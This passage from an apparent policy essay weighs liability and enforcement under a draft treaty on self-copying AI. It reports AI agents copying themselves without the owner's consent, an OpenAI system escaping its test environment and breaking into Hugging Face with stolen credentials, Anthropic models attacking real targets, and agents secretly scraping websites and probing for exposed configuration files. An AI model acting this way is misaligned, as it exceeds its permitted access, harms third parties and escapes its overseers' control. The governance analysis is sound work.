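The cloud service passes, and paragraph 2 also deals with a harder version of it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes an experiment in which agents do real work on a cluster of servers, to see whether they copy themselves under heavy load even though their instructions never mention copying. The company that owns such a cluster has given the agent the tools to start copies but has not agreed to these copies. Under the combined clause, the copying is an accident for the company to deal with. A government would presumably not want a report each time this happened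 on a company's own machines, so the reporting requirement in paragraph 3 as drafted is too broad here.

The general model also passes, and the accident now leads to a report and a clean-up instead of being treated as a deliberate release. The laboratory passes if it is honest. A laboratory studying how a worm spreads through a thousand devices would break the limit of 50 for a good reason, and a weapons programme could stay under the limit and declare itself defensive. The containment check shows that nothing is leaking today, but it cannot stop an officer from carrying the program out on a portable drive.

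Paragraph 1 plainly covers the state's preparation and release, though the preparation will often go undetected. The agency can best hide its role by starting from a published model, as the stranger does. Investigators who found a modified copy of GLM-5.2 in a ministry's television sets would have trouble telling whether an intelligence service or a hobbyist was responsible, and the accused government could blame a hobbyist and promise to investigate.

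The draft clause still gives the wrong result for the altered open weights. The stranger breaks national law if his state has passed one, but his state may do everything that "reasonable" requires and never find him. The publisher has broken no rule. The copies keep running, and the duty to remove them falls on governments that may not know where they are. Negotiators could require companies to test models before publishing their weights, which might stop the release of the next GLM-5.2. But that would not affect models already on private computers, and it would bring back the capability test, along with the arguments about unlocked machines.

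### Intent, negligence or strict responsibility

If a state were responsible only for what it intended, governments would find the treaty easy to sign, but the state would face no consequences for the accident. The incidents of 2026 show how much such a rule would leave out. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) describes how an OpenAI system escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to get information it needed to finish a task. Some legal experts told Tucker that criminal investigators would face an extremely high burden because they had no evidence that anybody designed the models to hack into other networks.

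Anthropic's experience is a reason not to make the clause depend on what the system intended. In July the company suggested, based on what its models had written in their reasoning, that they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. After a fuller investigation it no longer made so strong a claim. Claude Mythos 5 had kept attacking in reruns that made it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A tribunal that had to establish a model's beliefs would be relying on the kind of research that Anthropic had to revise within weeks.

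Negligence depends on what a careful person would have foreseen. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting anyone hurt but knowing it could happen. Testing can give developers the same knowledge. When Anthropic rebuilt one of the situations as a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, so their rates may not apply to real networks. Still, a company that has seen these results can hardly call the next break-in unforeseeable.

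A company that never ran the experiment therefore has a better excuse, so a negligence standard has to treat failure to test as carelessness. A tribunal would still have to decide which tests a careful company runs. Anthropic tested before release, but it had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its proper bounds.

Strict responsibility avoids these questions. Under the 1972 convention on damage from space objects, a state that launches a satellite must pay for damage on the ground whether or not it was careless. The Soviet Union eventually paid Canada three million Canadian dollars after one of its satellites, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada in 1978. The rule works because governments know who launched a satellite. For a self-copying model, the responsible state may be unknown, and a state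 that had to pay for every accident would have a strong reason not to report one.

The combined clause therefore uses all three standards. A breach of paragraph 1 requires intent, a failure to prevent requires carelessness, and the duties to report and clean up apply regardless of fault. A government can admit an accident without admitting a breach. The drawback is that victims get help but no automatic compensation.

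### Developer, deployer or state

A treaty makes states answerable to each other, but each state has to decide whom to pursue at home. The obvious choice is whoever ran the system, but that can mean two companies, as in Anthropic's incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the tests connected to the internet. The partner had built the tests, and Anthropic had supplied models without the safeguards against hacking that it puts on its public products, which is normal for such tests. Either company could have prevented the break-ins by checking the connection, so it seems fair to hold both responsible and let them divide the cost by contract.

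Lawsuits alone would be unreliable. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said there should be a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes, but his company was not taking legal action at the time, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). A national regulator can act even if the victim doesn't sue.

Deciding which state is responsible is harder. Suppose a stranger in Brazil alters a Chinese company's published model, and the copies end up in Canadian TV boxes. The combined clause requires Brazil to stop the stranger and leaves Canada most of the work of removing the copies. China only has to help, although the weights came from a company there. A Canadian negotiator would probably object to this division. But if the publisher's state were responsible for every later alteration, it could protect itself only by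 forbidding publication, so deciding whether to hold it responsible means deciding whether the treaty should allow open weights.

### Who decides doubtful cases

Each state could judge incidents on its own territory, as it does for most crimes, but it might then see only one accident at a time. Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that an outside firm, Asymmetric Security, traced rogue OpenAI agents to the websites of 55 organisations over about six months. Most of the data they collected was public, but the agents had also tried to find exposed configuration files and create accounts. The owner of any one site might have recorded only a minor anomaly. A treaty body that received every report could look for a pattern across them.

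Such a body could have experts settle factual questions, such as whether a network was sealed or whether two copies came from the same model. The meaning of the text is a political matter, and the members could vote on it, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did on aerosolised drugs. For example, they would have to decide whether a landlord who owns the TV boxes in his flats can give permission on behalf of his tenants.

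Neither process is fast enough to stop a spreading system. If the number of copies doubles every three days, there will be about a thousand times as many when a committee meets 30 days later. The duty in paragraph 3 to remove copies therefore applies even before anyone has decided who is to blame.

The states with the most advanced AI companies would probably also want a veto over findings. The MIRI draft gives the United States and China one each, so either could block a finding against itself. A two-thirds vote would prevent this, but a government that expected to lose such votes might never join.
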